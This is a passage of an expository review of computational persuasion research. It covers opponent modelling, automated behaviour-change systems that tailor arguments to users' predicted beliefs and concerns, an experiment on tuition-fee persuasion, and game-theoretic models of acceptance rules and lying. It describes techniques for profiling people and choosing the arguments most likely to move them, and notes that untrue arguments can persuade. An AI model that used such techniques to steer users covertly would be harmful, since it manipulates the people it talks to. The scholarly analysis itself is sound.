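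*Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* (Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues, 2013) estimates these probabilities from earlier dialogues by calculating how likely an opponent who asserts one argument is to know another. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the amount of information, so the paper approximates it by random sampling. Persuasion software for changing people's behaviour instead uses data about its users' beliefs and concerns. For cases where the persuader doubts the accuracy of the model, *Strategic Sequences of Arguments for Persuasion Using Decision Trees* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2017) lays out the possible dialogues as a tree and compares several standard decision rules for choosing a move.

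### When a prediction rules out failure

A cautious persuader may care more about avoiding a remark that ruins its case than about the chance of success. In *What Should an Agent Know Not to Fail in Persuasion?*, Yokohama and Takahashi (2016) work out what such a persuader must know about the target. Their persuader has a single prediction of what the target knows, with no probabilities.

In Yokohama and Takahashi's example, Alice wants Bob to apply with her to Charlie's laboratory. She knows that Charlie is strict, which she likes, and that he is generous. Bob wants a generous professor and refuses to work for a strict one, but he knows nothing about Charlie and is mildly against applying. Each formula has a strength, and an argument is as strong as the weakest formula in its support. The argument "Charlie is generous, so apply" has strength 2, which beats Bob's initial reluctance at strength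 1. But if Alice says that Charlie is strict, Bob can construct the argument "Charlie is strict, so don't apply", which has strength 3. Mentioning Charlie's generosity afterwards doesn't help, because the argument against applying is still stronger. Yokohama and Takahashi call a remark *fatal* if it leaves the persuader certain to lose when another remark would not have.

Alice's strategy avoids such remarks by predicting what Bob will believe after each possible move. She rejects any move that she expects to leave him believing the opposite of her claim, and prefers one that she expects to leave him believing the claim. Once she believes the claim and predicts that he does too, she stops. She therefore mentions that Charlie is generous and says no more. Everything she tells Bob is true, but he agrees to apply to a laboratory that he would not apply to if he knew what she knows.

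Yokohama and Takahashi prove that the strategy never loses if the prediction matches the target's actual knowledge exactly and the persuader has an opening move after which the target doesn't believe the opposite of the claim. "Never loses" means only that the target doesn't end up believing the opposite. She may still be undecided, so the theorem does not guarantee persuasion.

A stronger result holds for an easier target, one who starts with no argument for the opposite of the claim. The persuader succeeds even with an incomplete prediction, by stating the claim and adding nothing. The target accepts the claim because she has no counterargument, much as Black had to accept p because White had asserted it.

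In other cases an incomplete prediction can lead to serious failure. Alice may need to predict more than the parts of Bob's knowledge that would matter if they pooled everything they knew. Yokohama and Takahashi show this with an example that uses letters as symbols. The laboratory case can illustrate it. Suppose Bob would also apply to any laboratory near his home, and this matters more to him than his dislike of strict professors. Alice knows that Charlie's laboratory is nearby. If they pooled their knowledge, the argument from distance would defeat the argument from strictness. A prediction limited to what would matter after pooling therefore includes Bob's wish to stay near home but leaves out his dislike of strictness.

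The argument from distance never comes up in the actual dialogue, because the rules let Alice give only reasons she accepts, and she doesn't regard distance as a reason. When Bob rejects her proposal, she can answer that Charlie is strict or that he is generous. Her prediction includes no objection to either answer, so in following the strategy she may say that Charlie is strict, which loses her the dialogue.

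Alice's prediction doesn't have to be complete to prevent this. Yokohama and Takahashi show that it is enough to include everything Bob knows that supports an unopposed argument at any point where a remark by Alice would turn him against the proposal. Their proof also requires that, after any such remark, nothing Bob knows attacks the arguments her prediction missed. But to identify these parts of his knowledge, Alice would have to survey every dialogue they could have, which would require already knowing what Bob knows.

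## Automated persuasion systems for behaviour change

A program that talks to thousands of strangers cannot learn everything it would need to know about each one, but it can ask a few questions and fill the gaps from surveys of similar people. Hunter (2016), in *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*, calls such programs automated persuasion systems and proposes using them to help people drink less, take more exercise, finish a course of antibiotics or stop texting while driving.

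### The system argues and the user chooses from a menu

When Hunter wrote, software for changing habits mostly relied on questionnaires, diaries, games and reminders. It assumed that users already accepted the case for the better habit, or left that case implicit. Hunter wanted a program that would argue for the habit and respond to objections.

In his example, the system suggests an exercise class, and the user selects the reply that exercise classes are boring. The system suggests indoor climbing, and the user selects the reply that it is too expensive. The system then asks whether the user works. The user answers no, so the system mentions that the local sports centre runs a free climbing course for people registered as unemployed. The user agrees to try it.

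The system can put forward any argument, but the user can only answer questions, pick objections from a menu, or rate their agreement with an argument on a five-point scale. Hunter chose this restricted interface because he thought richer conversation in natural language was not feasible in the short term. Because objections come from a menu, users cannot raise one that the designers did not foresee, though they may still have it in mind and act on it.

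The persuader's model of the user can cover beliefs, preferences, goals and habits. The system fills it in by asking questions, recording earlier sessions, or assigning the user to a class of similar people. The system also needs to consider the risk that the user will leave. Suppose one argument convinces 60% of the people who hear it out, but takes so long that a third of users give up first. It then convinces only 40% of all users, so a single sentence that convinces 45% of them is the better choice.

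Hunter judges these systems by how many people they persuade. He says that persuasion "is not normative", meaning that an argument can persuade even if it is inconsistent, irrational or untrue. For example, some audiences are convinced by the argument that homeopathy must have some basis because it has lasted so long. He adds that such arguments can backfire and may be ethically unacceptable, but nothing in the model of the user rules them out.

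### Belief in an argument as a sum

Hunter describes two ways of adding probabilities to an argumentation framework. In the *constellations* approach, the persuader is unsure which arguments and attacks the target is aware of. In the *epistemic* approach, the framework is fixed, and the probabilities represent how strongly the target believes each argument. The epistemic approach suits a restricted interface, because a user who cannot add arguments can reject an argument only by disbelieving it.

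Formally, the model is a probability distribution P over all sets of arguments. The belief in a single argument a is the total probability of the sets that contain it:

P(a) = the sum of P(X) over every set X that contains a

Let a be the argument for joining the stop-smoking programme, and let b be a student's worry about stress, which attacks a. Suppose the adviser models the student as follows.

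| Set of arguments the student believes | Probability | Counts towards belief in a | Counts towards belief in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| {b} | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| {a, b} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.2 | – | – |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Her belief in a, written P(a), is 0.3. P({a}) is lower, at 0.2, because it covers only the case in which she believes a and nothing else. She believes an argument to some degree if her belief in it is above 0.5, and disbelieves it to some degree if her belief is below 0.5, so here she believes b and disbelieves a.

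Those two beliefs are consistent with b attacking a. Under the usual rationality constraint, if b attacks a and P(b) > 0.5, then P(a) ≤ 0.5. The constraint applies to each argument's total probability, so the model may still give the set {a, b} some probability. A stricter constraint, P(a) + P(b) ≤ 1, also holds here because the sum is 0.9.

Neither constraint requires the student to believe an argument just because nothing attacks it. She may doubt b without having a counterargument and still believe a, for example with P(b) = 0.2 and P(a) = 0.7, whereas under Dung's conditions b would be in and a would be out. She may also disbelieve both. The constraints are optional, and a modeller who drops them can describe a student who believes both a and b.

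### What happens to belief after a move

A persuader needs a rule for updating the distribution when it states an argument. The simplest rule is for a credulous target. When the persuader states a, the probability of each set without a moves to the same set with a added. In the example, {a} then has 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and {a, b} has 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The student now believes a to degree 1 and still believes b to degree 0.6, which breaks the rationality constraint. A modeller who wants her to be both credulous and rational must also make her drop b, which moves all the probability to {a}. Hunter leaves this choice to the modeller, who may assume that an audience is credulous, sceptical or rational.

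Distributions of this kind soon become too large to handle. The experiment described below used one framework of 106 arguments, which have about 8 × 10³¹ possible sets. Hadoux and colleagues therefore store one number for each argument and update those numbers directly. Their rule has two steps:

1. An objection lowers belief in a. If the target believes at least one attacker of a to a degree above 0.5, multiply the initial belief in a by (1 − the initial belief in b) for every attacker b.
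2. A successful answer restores some of it. If a has attackers and belief in each of them ends at 0.5 or below, take the gap between the reduced belief in a and 1. Multiply that gap by (1 − the final belief in b) for every attacker b, and add the result to the reduced belief.

The next table applies the rule to three made-up students. As before, c is the reply that the programme includes yoga.

| Student | Initial belief in a | Initial belief in b | Initial belief in c | Belief in a after b | Final belief in a |
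|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

For the first student, the worry reduces belief in a to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The reply reduces belief in the worry to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so belief in a rises to 0.24 + 0.72 × 0.76, or about 0.79. The third student doubts the claim about yoga, so the reply fails and belief in a stays at 0.24. With Dung's labels, c would have reinstated a for all three students.

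Experiments with people partly support this kind of rule. Hunter cites a study by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues in which participants rated their confidence in an argument before and after others attacked and defended it. An attack did not necessarily reduce confidence to zero, and defeating the attacker with a further argument did not necessarily restore it to its maximum. Hadoux and colleagues therefore want belief in a defended argument to end below its initial level. Their formula does not guarantee this. The second student's belief in a rises from 0.6 to 0.77, so she ends up more convinced than if nobody had mentioned stress. Hadoux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested rules that weaken an argument's influence along a chain against people's behaviour.

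### Epistemic graphs

These frameworks contain only attacks, but people also give reasons that support a claim. In 2020 Hunter, Sylwia Polberg and Matthias Thimm published work on *epistemic graphs*, which can represent both attack and support. A label on each arrow shows whether one argument influences another positively, negatively or in some other way. The modeller then writes constraints on the beliefs.

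Suppose s is the argument that giving up smoking saves money, which supports a. The adviser might write two constraints for a particular student:

- P(b) > 0.5 → P(a) ≤ 0.5
- P(s) > 0.5 ∧ P(b) ≤ 0.5 → P(a) > 0.5

The first is the rationality constraint again. The second means that the money will convince her once she no longer worries about stress. For a student who would join for the money regardless, the modeller would delete the first constraint and drop the condition about b from the second, leaving the arrows unchanged. An epistemic graph can therefore represent two people who see the same connections between arguments but weigh them differently, which Dung's labels cannot do.

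The extra freedom means that somebody must find out which constraints fit which people. Hadoux and colleagues mention epistemic graphs as a possible improvement to their system, but their experiment used only attacks.

### Why concerns are separate from beliefs

The professor in the charity example believed that the hospital charity funded hearing equipment, but gave money only because of the research. To capture such differences, Hadoux and colleagues label each argument with the *concerns* it relates to. A concern may be something the user wants to keep, such as good health during exams, or achieve, such as good marks.

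One argument for abolishing university tuition fees is that they leave graduates with massive debts, which relates to the concern "student finances". Another is that fees lead universities to invest in leisure facilities rather than education, which relates to the concern "education". A student from a rich family may believe the first argument without being moved by it, and may disbelieve the second even though she cares a great deal about education. The persuader needs evidence to overcome her disbelief in the second argument, but needs a different argument to replace the first, because evidence about debt won't make her care about it.

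The concern labels do not show which side an argument supports. "Fees pay for better teaching" and "fees divert money from teaching" are both about education but support opposite conclusions. The system uses the argumentation framework to determine which side an argument helps, and uses the concerns only to choose among the arguments on its own side.

A concern never cancels an attack, unlike the *values* in an older approach that Trevor Bench-Capon developed. In that approach, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Values can therefore change which arguments win.

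### Searching for the best dialogue

Hadoux and colleagues combine the two kinds of information by giving every possible dialogue a reward:

reward = concern score × predicted final belief in the persuasion goal

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The system computes the concern score by comparing the replies it gave with other replies it could have given to the same objections. The score is lower when the unused replies address concerns that people like the user tend to rank higher. In the paper's example, a concern score of 0.75 and a predicted belief of 0.8 give a reward of 0.6.

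Because the reward is the product of the predicted belief and the concern score, a dialogue that does badly on either gets a low reward. But the system may choose a dialogue that it predicts will be less convincing. For example, a dialogue with a predicted belief of 0.9 and a concern score of 0.4 has a reward of 0.36, while one with 0.6 and 0.7 has a reward of 0.42. This choice makes sense if the predicted belief is too high for arguments that users don't care about, which is plausible because the update rule ignores concerns.

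The system can't evaluate every possible dialogue because there are far too many, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many dialogues from the current position. Each simulation starts with moves that have done well so far, though the system also tries moves it has rarely tried, and continues to a possible end of the dialogue. The system then computes the reward and credits it to the moves that led there. After 1,000 simulations, it makes the move with the best record, waits for the user's reply, and repeats the search from the new position.

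To simulate a user, the system draws a degree of belief at random from survey data for each objection on the menu, and keeps the objection if that degree is above 0.5. It ranks the objections it keeps by the user's likely beliefs and preferences, then picks a random number of them from the top of the ranking, because people do not always say everything they think.

The planners in the previous section looked for a sequence of arguments with a proven probability of success. Tree search gives no such proof, but it can handle over a hundred arguments and usually returns a result within half a second to five seconds.

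### The experiment on tuition fees

Hadoux and colleagues tested the system on whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. They wrote 146 arguments based on newspapers and online forums, and built two overlapping frameworks, one for keeping the fees and one for abolishing them. They then recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nobody could take part in more than one stage.

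| Purpose | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 80 for each of 13 groups of arguments | Rate agreement with each argument from −5 to 5 |
| Concerns | At least 40 for each group | Choose one to three concerns for each argument |
| Preferences | 110 | Rank the concerns, take a ten-item personality test and give personal details |
| Persuasion | 245 | Give an opinion, talk to one of two systems, and give the opinion again |

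The ratings gave the system a distribution of beliefs for each argument. An average would often have been misleading. For the argument that everyone should contribute to university education because it is an investment in the economy, the best description combined a group with extreme views at either end (15% of the weight) and a group spread around the middle (85%).

In the third stage, the researchers tried to spare users a long questionnaire by training a decision tree for each pair of concerns. Each tree predicts which of the two a person would rank higher, based on their personality and circumstances. The tree for economy and fairness, for example, uses conscientiousness and neuroticism. The paper lists eleven concerns, although it mentions twelve in the text. Eleven concerns form 55 pairs, which is a lot of trees to train on data from 110 people.

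In the final stage, participants used a slider from −3 to 3, excluding 0, to say how strongly they opposed or favoured abolishing the fees. The system then argued for the opposite side. It stated its goal, the participant picked one or more objections from a menu, and the system replied to them. Participants could also use the menu to accept an argument or reject it for an unlisted reason. The tailored system chose its replies by tree search. The baseline used the same frameworks and interface but chose replies at random.

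The changes in opinion below come from the tables in the preprint by Hadoux and colleagues. A positive change is towards the side the system argued for.

| Result | Tailored system | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Moved towards the system's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Moved away | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Average change | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Average change when the system defended fees | 0.146 (100 people) | 0.094 (94 people) |
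| Average change when the system opposed fees | 0.224 (26 people) | 0.309 (25 people) |

The average changes differ by 0.023 on a scale six points wide. The tailored system moved slightly more people towards its side, but it also moved more people away from it.

Hadoux and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the results favour the tailored system, because opinions changed significantly among its users (p = 0.018) but not among users of the baseline (p = 0.836). This argument is weak because one change can be statistically significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other, and the paper reports no direct test of that difference. It does compare the two groups' final opinions, and finds no significant difference. The preprint's abstract called the tailored system "superior" to the baseline, but the journal version's abstract says only that the study compares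 them.

The baseline's p-value is also strange. It was 0.165 for the 94 people to whom the baseline defended fees. The other 25 moved further in the intended direction on average, so including them should have strengthened the evidence, but the p-value rose to 0.836. The most likely explanation is that the combined test used the raw slider positions. Opponents of fees who were won over moved left on the slider and supporters who were won over moved right, so their changes would partly cancel out.

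The results for dialogues in which the system defended fees avoid this problem, since every success there is a move in the same direction. They are also the best evidence for tailoring. The change was significant with the tailored system (p = 0.004) but not with the baseline. The difference between the averages is still small, at about 0.05, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

### When every objection gets an answer

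The tailored system also left objections unanswered in 2% of its dialogues, compared with 19% of the baseline's. Any advantage of the tailored system might therefore come from answering more objections rather than from choosing answers that suit the user.

Hadoux and colleagues report separate results for *complete* dialogues, in which the system answered every objection and the user never rejected an argument for an unlisted reason. In these dialogues, the baseline had the larger average change (0.203 against 0.165), but the tailored system moved more people towards its side (55.8% against 49.4%). (The paper's discussion gives 55.77% as the figure for all users of the tailored system, but its table gives that figure for complete dialogues and 51.6% for all users.) The systems' choices helped determine which dialogues were complete, so the two groups being compared may contain different kinds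 of people.

Complete dialogues also test Dung's labels. In each one, the arguments exchanged give the persuasion goal the label "in", so a target who followed the labels would accept it. Yet 37.5% of the tailored system's users in such dialogues moved away from the goal, and another 6.7% did not move. This supports the authors' decision not to use the labels as predictions. It doesn't show that their update rule predicts better, since they report no comparison between the beliefs it predicted and those the users ended with.

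In 15% of the tailored dialogues and 18% of the baseline ones, the user disagreed with an argument but found no suitable objection on the menu. The researchers found no significant association between the length of a dialogue and the change in opinion, although they had expected long dialogues to be less effective.

For a programme about behaviour change, the experiment's largest gap is that it measured participants' opinions on a national policy immediately after the conversation, rather than what they later did. Hadoux and colleagues note that even intending to change one's behaviour is different from changing it, and leave the link between belief and action to later work.

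### Separating the effects of beliefs and concerns

The experiment cannot show whether beliefs or concerns contributed more, because the tailored system used both and the baseline used neither. Hadoux and colleagues say it would be desirable to test a belief-only system and a concern-only system separately. These trials would also show whether multiplying the two scores is better than using either alone.

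In 2019, Hadoux and Hunter tested the use of concerns separately, with an earlier program that tried to persuade people to commute by bicycle. When a user raised an objection, the program chose the reply whose concern the user ranked highest. It did not model how far users believed the arguments. In a study with 100 participants, its dialogues were more persuasive than randomly generated ones.

Also in 2019, Lisa Chalaguine, Hunter and colleagues used concerns in a chatbot that encouraged people to do more sport. The following year, Chalaguine and Hunter built a chatbot about university fees from more than 1,000 crowdsourced arguments. Users could type objections in their own words. The chatbot found the most similar argument in its graph, then chose a counterargument that seemed to address the user's concern. This chatbot was also more persuasive than a baseline.

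The chatbot about fees took the user's concern from what the user had just typed, while the tree-search system predicted it from personality and personal details. A remark about debt is fairly direct evidence that somebody cares about money, and the prediction is much less direct. Hadoux and colleagues did not check whether the predicted preferences matched the objections that people chose in the debate about fees. They had checked this for cycling and sport, and assumed that the results would carry over.

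Labelling arguments by what matters to people seems workable. In related research with a chatbot that collected arguments, Chalaguine and colleagues found that people tended to assign the same or similar values to a given argument. Researchers can therefore label each argument once for all users and ask each user only how they rank the concerns.

The evidence for modelling beliefs is less direct. Hadoux and colleagues cite studies in which people's belief in an argument was closely related to how convincing they found it, and others in which probabilities described people's judgements better than Dung's labels did. These studies support recording beliefs, but they do not show that a system persuades more people by using them. The belief model in the fees experiment was also barely personalised. It used the user's own opinion on fees, but relied on earlier participants' ratings for every other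 argument, so it could not detect that a particular user doubted a reply. The researchers chose this approach because repeated questions might have driven users away.

All these systems date from 2021 or earlier, before language models made free conversation with a computer ordinary. Programs no longer need menus, or a stored graph to find a reply to a typed objection. A persuader still has to work out what a particular person believes and cares about, and researchers have begun to use language models to track a target's beliefs during a conversation. Free text provides more evidence about the person than a menu choice, but it also makes experiments harder to interpret, because two systems that write their own replies can differ in wording, length and tone as well as in their model of the user. In the fees experiment, both systems used the same prewritten arguments, so any difference between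 them had to come from which arguments they chose and when.

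## Persuasion under acceptance rules written as implications

So far, the persuader has estimated what the target believes and chosen what to say. A target can also reason about the persuader. Someone deciding on a request often can't check the facts behind it, but may know roughly how people make up a story and can word the conditions for a "yes" accordingly. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) work out when this succeeds. They call the persuader the speaker and the target the listener.

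In Glazer and Rubinstein's opening example, the hostess at a full bar in Tel Aviv told a visitor that once the bar was full, people could get in only to join a friend already inside. The visitor then claimed to have a friend inside, and later remarked that without her explanation they wouldn't have known which lie to tell. Her rule gave everybody the same useful lie, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein look for rules that give a useful lie only to people the target would want to accept anyway.

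### A codex and the lies it suggests

The persuader's situation consists of K yes/no facts, v₁ to v_K. A *profile* gives each fact a value, so with three facts 110 means that v₁ and v₂ are true and v₃ is false. The persuader knows the true profile and wants the target to accept whatever it is. The target doesn't know the true profile and wants to accept only if it belongs to a certain set A.

Before the persuader speaks, the target announces a codex L, a set of if-then rules, and commits to accepting any declared profile that satisfies them all. In a rule such as v₁ ∧ ¬v₂ → v₃, the antecedent (the "if" part) lists one or more facts or their negations, and the consequent (the "then" part) is a single other fact or its negation. The codex must be *coherent*, meaning that two rules may not have contradictory consequents if their antecedents can both be true. For example, v₁ → v₃ and v₂ → ¬v₃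 can't appear together, because somebody for whom v₁ and v₂ are both true could rightly complain that the rules conflict. Unlike the implications in the cognitive planner, which are beliefs of the target, these rules are conditions for acceptance.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the persuader doesn't treat the codex as a puzzle to solve from scratch, but starts from the truth:

1. If the true profile satisfies the codex, declare it.
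2. If not, find a rule that the true profile breaks, and change the fact in its consequent so that the rule holds. Declare the new profile if it satisfies the whole codex. Otherwise return to the true profile and try another broken rule.
3. If nothing works, declare the truth.

The *guidance relation*, written ⇒ here, describes where this search can lead. It also allows several changes at once, provided that each has its own rule:

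s ⇒ s′ exactly when, for every fact on which s and s′ differ, L contains a rule whose antecedent is true in both s and s′ and whose consequent gives that fact its value in s′.

T(L) is the set of profiles that satisfy L, and the target would accept any of them. P(L) is the set of profiles from which ⇒ leads to a member of T(L), so a persuader with any profile in P(L) can get a "yes". Every profile leads to itself, so P(L) includes T(L). A codex L *implements* A if P(L) = A. It implements A *truthfully* if T(L) = A as well, in which case nobody needs to lie.

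Suppose a committee asks job candidates to compare three plans, a, b and c. Let v₁ be "I prefer a to b", v₂ "I prefer b to c" and v₃ "I prefer c to a". The committee wants candidates with consistent preferences, which excludes only 111 (all three true) and 000 (all three false), because those preferences are circular. The obvious codex, with the two rules v₁ ∧ v₂ → ¬v₃ and ¬v₁ ∧ ¬v₂ → v₃, fails because a candidate with 111 can see that he breaks the first rule, change v₃ to satisfy it, and pass with 110. Glazer and Rubinstein's codex therefore adds v₁ ∧ ¬v₃ → ¬v₂ and ¬v₂ ∧ v₃ → v₁.

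| Candidate | True profile | Rule it breaks | Profile the rule leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100 (a, then c, then b) | none | – | passes by telling the truth |
| Bob | 110 (a, then b, then c) | v₁ ∧ ¬v₃ → ¬v₂ | 100 | passes by lying |
| Carol | 111 (a circle) | v₁ ∧ v₂ → ¬v₃ | 110 | fails |

The new rules reject Bob's preferences, 110, even though they are consistent. The committee has to reject 110 because Carol's search leads her there. Bob can still get in because he is one step from 100, while Carol would need two steps to reach it. The remaining rules treat 001 and 000 in the same way. All six consistent candidates can pass, but two of them have to lie to do so.

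### The same condition in three wordings

A principal wants people who have the same attitude to three scenarios, so A = {111, 000}. Each codex below accepts exactly these two profiles.

| Codex | Who can get a "yes" |
|---|---|
| The second and third answers must match the first | everybody |
| The second answer must match the first, and the third must match the second | everybody except 100 and 011 |
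| With the scenarios in a circle, if an answer differs from the next one, the answer after that must match the next one | only 111 and 000 |

Suppose a persuader's true profile is 100. Under the top codex, this profile breaks v₁ → v₂ and v₁ → v₃, and repairing both gives 111. Under the middle codex, it breaks only v₁ → v₂, and repairing that gives 110, which also fails. Under the bottom codex, 100 again leads to 110, but every rejected profile there leads to another rejected profile. The sequence runs from 100 to 110, 010, 011, 001, 101 and back to 100. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies".

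The three codices are logically equivalent, so a theory based only on the content of a condition cannot distinguish them. Eliaz and Rubinstein (2025), in *Wasonian Persuasion*, find a similar effect in persuaders' claims. A drug company can claim that everybody who takes its drug recovers, or that nobody who failed to recover had taken it. The claims are equivalent, but one can be more persuasive than the other to patients who judge them by sampling past cases.

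### What a codex can and cannot achieve

Whether a target can implement a set truthfully depends on circles of this kind. Two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Linking all neighbours within the set that the target wants to reject divides that set into connected pieces. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some codex implements A truthfully exactly when every connected piece contains a closed loop. In the hiring example, the rejected profiles 111 and 000 are not neighbours, so there is no loop and the committee has to let some candidates lie.

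Sometimes lying doesn't help either. Suppose the committee describes a dilemma with three possible solutions and wants decisive people, who find exactly one of them appropriate. Then A = {100, 010, 001}, and no codex implements it. To see why, suppose some codex L does.

- If L accepts all three profiles in A, it must still reject 000, so 000 breaks a rule. Every fact is false in 000, so the antecedent of that rule contains only negations and its consequent is a plain fact, as in ¬v₁ ∧ ¬v₂ → v₃. Repairing the rule makes one fact true. This gives a profile in A, which L accepts, so a persuader with 000 gets in.
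- If L rejects one of the three, say 001, it must lead that persuader to an accepted one, say 010. These two profiles agree only on v₁, which is false in both. The rule that makes v₂ true must therefore be ¬v₁ → v₂. But 000 breaks this rule too, and repairing it leads to 010, so again a persuader with 000 gets in.

The rules v₁ → v₃, v₂ → v₁ and v₃ → v₂ implement the complement of A, which is {000, 110, 101, 011, 111}. Only 000 and 111 satisfy all three rules.

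| True profile | Rule it breaks | Profile the rule leads to | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | v₁ → v₃ | 111 | yes |
| 101 | v₃ → v₂ | 111 | yes |
| 011 | v₂ → v₁ | 111 | yes |
| 100 | v₁ → v₃ | 101 | no |
| 010 | v₂ → v₁ | 110 | no |
| 001 | v₃ → v₂ | 011 | no |

Under the general theorem, some codex implements A exactly when every connected piece of the rejected set contains either a loop or a profile r that has a neighbour s in A, where s also has a neighbour t in A. In the second case, the target can reject s and guide persuaders from r to s and from s to t, as the committee did with Carol and Bob. The decisive candidates have no such s and t, because all three neighbours of 000 are in A but none of them has a neighbour in A.

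A target may therefore do best by demanding more than it wants. If it wants to accept people who share at least two of its three opinions, it can write a codex that only 111 satisfies and that guides persuaders to add one opinion to those they share. Those who share two then claim all three and pass, while those who share fewer still fail. Here again, no codex would accept the right people without some of them lying. With three or more facts, truthful implementation is always possible if fewer profiles deserve a "yes" than there are facts.

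### How people search for a lie

Glazer and Rubinstein tested the search procedure online with people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first said whether they usually went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then saw a codex of six rules about the same three facts. To enter a lottery for $100, they had to answer again in a way that satisfied the codex, and they knew nobody could check the answers.

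| Participant's original answers | Passes, according to the model | Actually passed | Median time of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the codex | 100% | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Break it, but lead to an accepted profile | 100% | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Break it and lead to no accepted profile | 0% | 36% | 317 seconds |

The success rates fall in the predicted order. Two of the eight profiles satisfied the codex, so random answers would have passed 25% of the time. The people the codex was meant to stop passed only somewhat more often than that. The codex would still be a poor filter, because it would let in over a third of those people and turn away nearly half of those it was meant to help.

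The choice of lie is better evidence for the procedure. Of the 97 people in the middle row who passed, 68% declared the profile that the guidance relation predicts. Of these 97, 72 had the true profile 111 or 010, from which both accepted profiles were one change away but the codex led only to 011. 75% of the 72 chose 011. They may have done so because two rules lead to 011, so Glazer and Rubinstein ran a second experiment with a codex that guides people with 010 to the other accepted profile. In that experiment, 65% of the 78 people in the corresponding group who passed declared the predicted profile.

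Many of those who failed also behaved as the model assumes. In the first experiment, 251 people whose original answers broke the codex failed to find an accepted profile, and 56% of them repeated their original answers. Glazer and Rubinstein don't claim that the procedure describes behaviour precisely. Their results suggest that people commonly begin with it, but that many go on to find a lie it wouldn't lead them to.

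### Two persuaders who contradict each other

A target who can question two people with opposed interests can do more. In *Magical Implementation*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2024) describe two exam invigilators who saw one student whisper to another. Neither invigilator has seen the exam, which contains the equation α + 1 = 4. One dislikes the student who heard the whisper and says the whisper was "α = 3", which would be cheating. The other likes the student and says it was only advice to solve α + 1 = 4 first. The friendly invigilator's story is more credible. If it is true, the hostile invigilator could have solved the equation and made up "α = 3". If the whisper was "α = 3", the friendly invigilator could hardly have guessed which equation was in the exam.

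Glazer and Rubinstein turn this into a method for awarding a prize that exactly one of two persuaders deserves. The target gives each persuader a codex that correctly describes when that persuader deserves the prize, and each then declares a profile. If both declarations favour the same person, that person wins. If each persuader claims the prize, the target checks which declaration could have been a lie. Under the *honest-cheater asymmetry principle*, or *one-way cheating principle*, persuader i wins if j's codex could have guided j to j's declaration when i's is true, but i's codex could not have guided i to i's declaration when j's is true. If neither test picks a winner, nobody gets the prize.

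*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) presents an example from Glazer and Rubinstein's work on this method. Pro deserves the prize if exactly one of three facts is true, and Con deserves it otherwise. Pro's winning set is therefore {100, 010, 001}, the one that no codex can implement with a single persuader.

| Codex | Rule | Profile that breaks it | Profile it leads to |
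|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | ¬v₁ ∧ v₂ → ¬v₃ | 011 | 010 |
| Pro | v₁ ∧ v₂ → v₃ | 110 | 111 |
| Pro | v₁ ∧ v₃ → ¬v₂ | 111 | 101 |
| Pro | v₁ ∧ ¬v₂ → ¬v₃ | 101 | 100 |
| Pro | ¬v₁ ∧ ¬v₂ → v₃ | 000 | 001 |
| Con | v₂ ∧ ¬v₃ → v₁ | 010 | 110 |
| Con | ¬v₁ ∧ v₃ → v₂ | 001 | 011 |
| Con | ¬v₂ ∧ ¬v₃ → ¬v₁ | 100 | 000 |

Suppose the truth is 110. Con deserves the prize and declares 110. Pro's codex leads from 110 to 111, then to 101 and finally to 100, which Pro declares. The target compares the two declarations. If 110 were true, Pro would have declared 100, as Pro did. If 100 were true, Con would have declared 000, not 110. The target concludes that Con is honest and the truth is 110.

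In this example, Pro keeps searching from each new profile, whereas the persuader in the 2012 model returns to the truth after every failed attempt. If Pro did that here, 111 would fail. Pro would then have no other broken rule to try and would admit to 110, and Con would still win.

The next table gives the declarations for every possible truth. Its last column, worked out from the two codices, contains a lie that would let the wrong person win the prize.

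| Truth | Pro declares | Con declares | A lie that would beat the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 000 | Con: 101 |
| 010 | 010 | 110 | Con: 011 |
| 001 | 001 | 011 | Con: 000 |
| 110 | 100 | 110 | Pro: 010 |
| 101 | 100 | 101 | none |
| 011 | 010 | 011 | Pro: 001 |
| 000 | 001 | 000 | Pro: 100 |
| 111 | 100 | 111 | none |

No pair of declarations occurs twice, so the target can work out the exact truth if both persuaders search as assumed. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the target can identify the deserving persuader however the profiles are divided between two persuaders. Their construction arranges all the profiles in one loop of neighbours and guides each persuader from an undeserving profile to the next one round the loop. The loop runs in only one direction, so if a lie can lead from s to t, none can lead back from t to s.

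The target may also need to keep some of its knowledge secret. The friendly invigilator is afraid to name an equation that might not be in the exam. If the target announced which equation was in the exam, the friendly invigilator could lie safely, and the asymmetry would disappear. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, however, the method works only if the target reveals part of what it knows.

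### Persuaders who search better than assumed

These results depend on the target knowing how the persuader searches. Suppose Carol doesn't give up at 110 but treats it as her new starting point. That profile breaks the same rule as Bob's true profile, so she moves on to 100 and passes. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, against persuaders who repeat the search in this way, a target can implement only the sets that some codex implements truthfully. A circle of lies still works, because repeating the search takes the persuader round the circle. But the committee in the hiring example can no longer keep Carol out with any codex.

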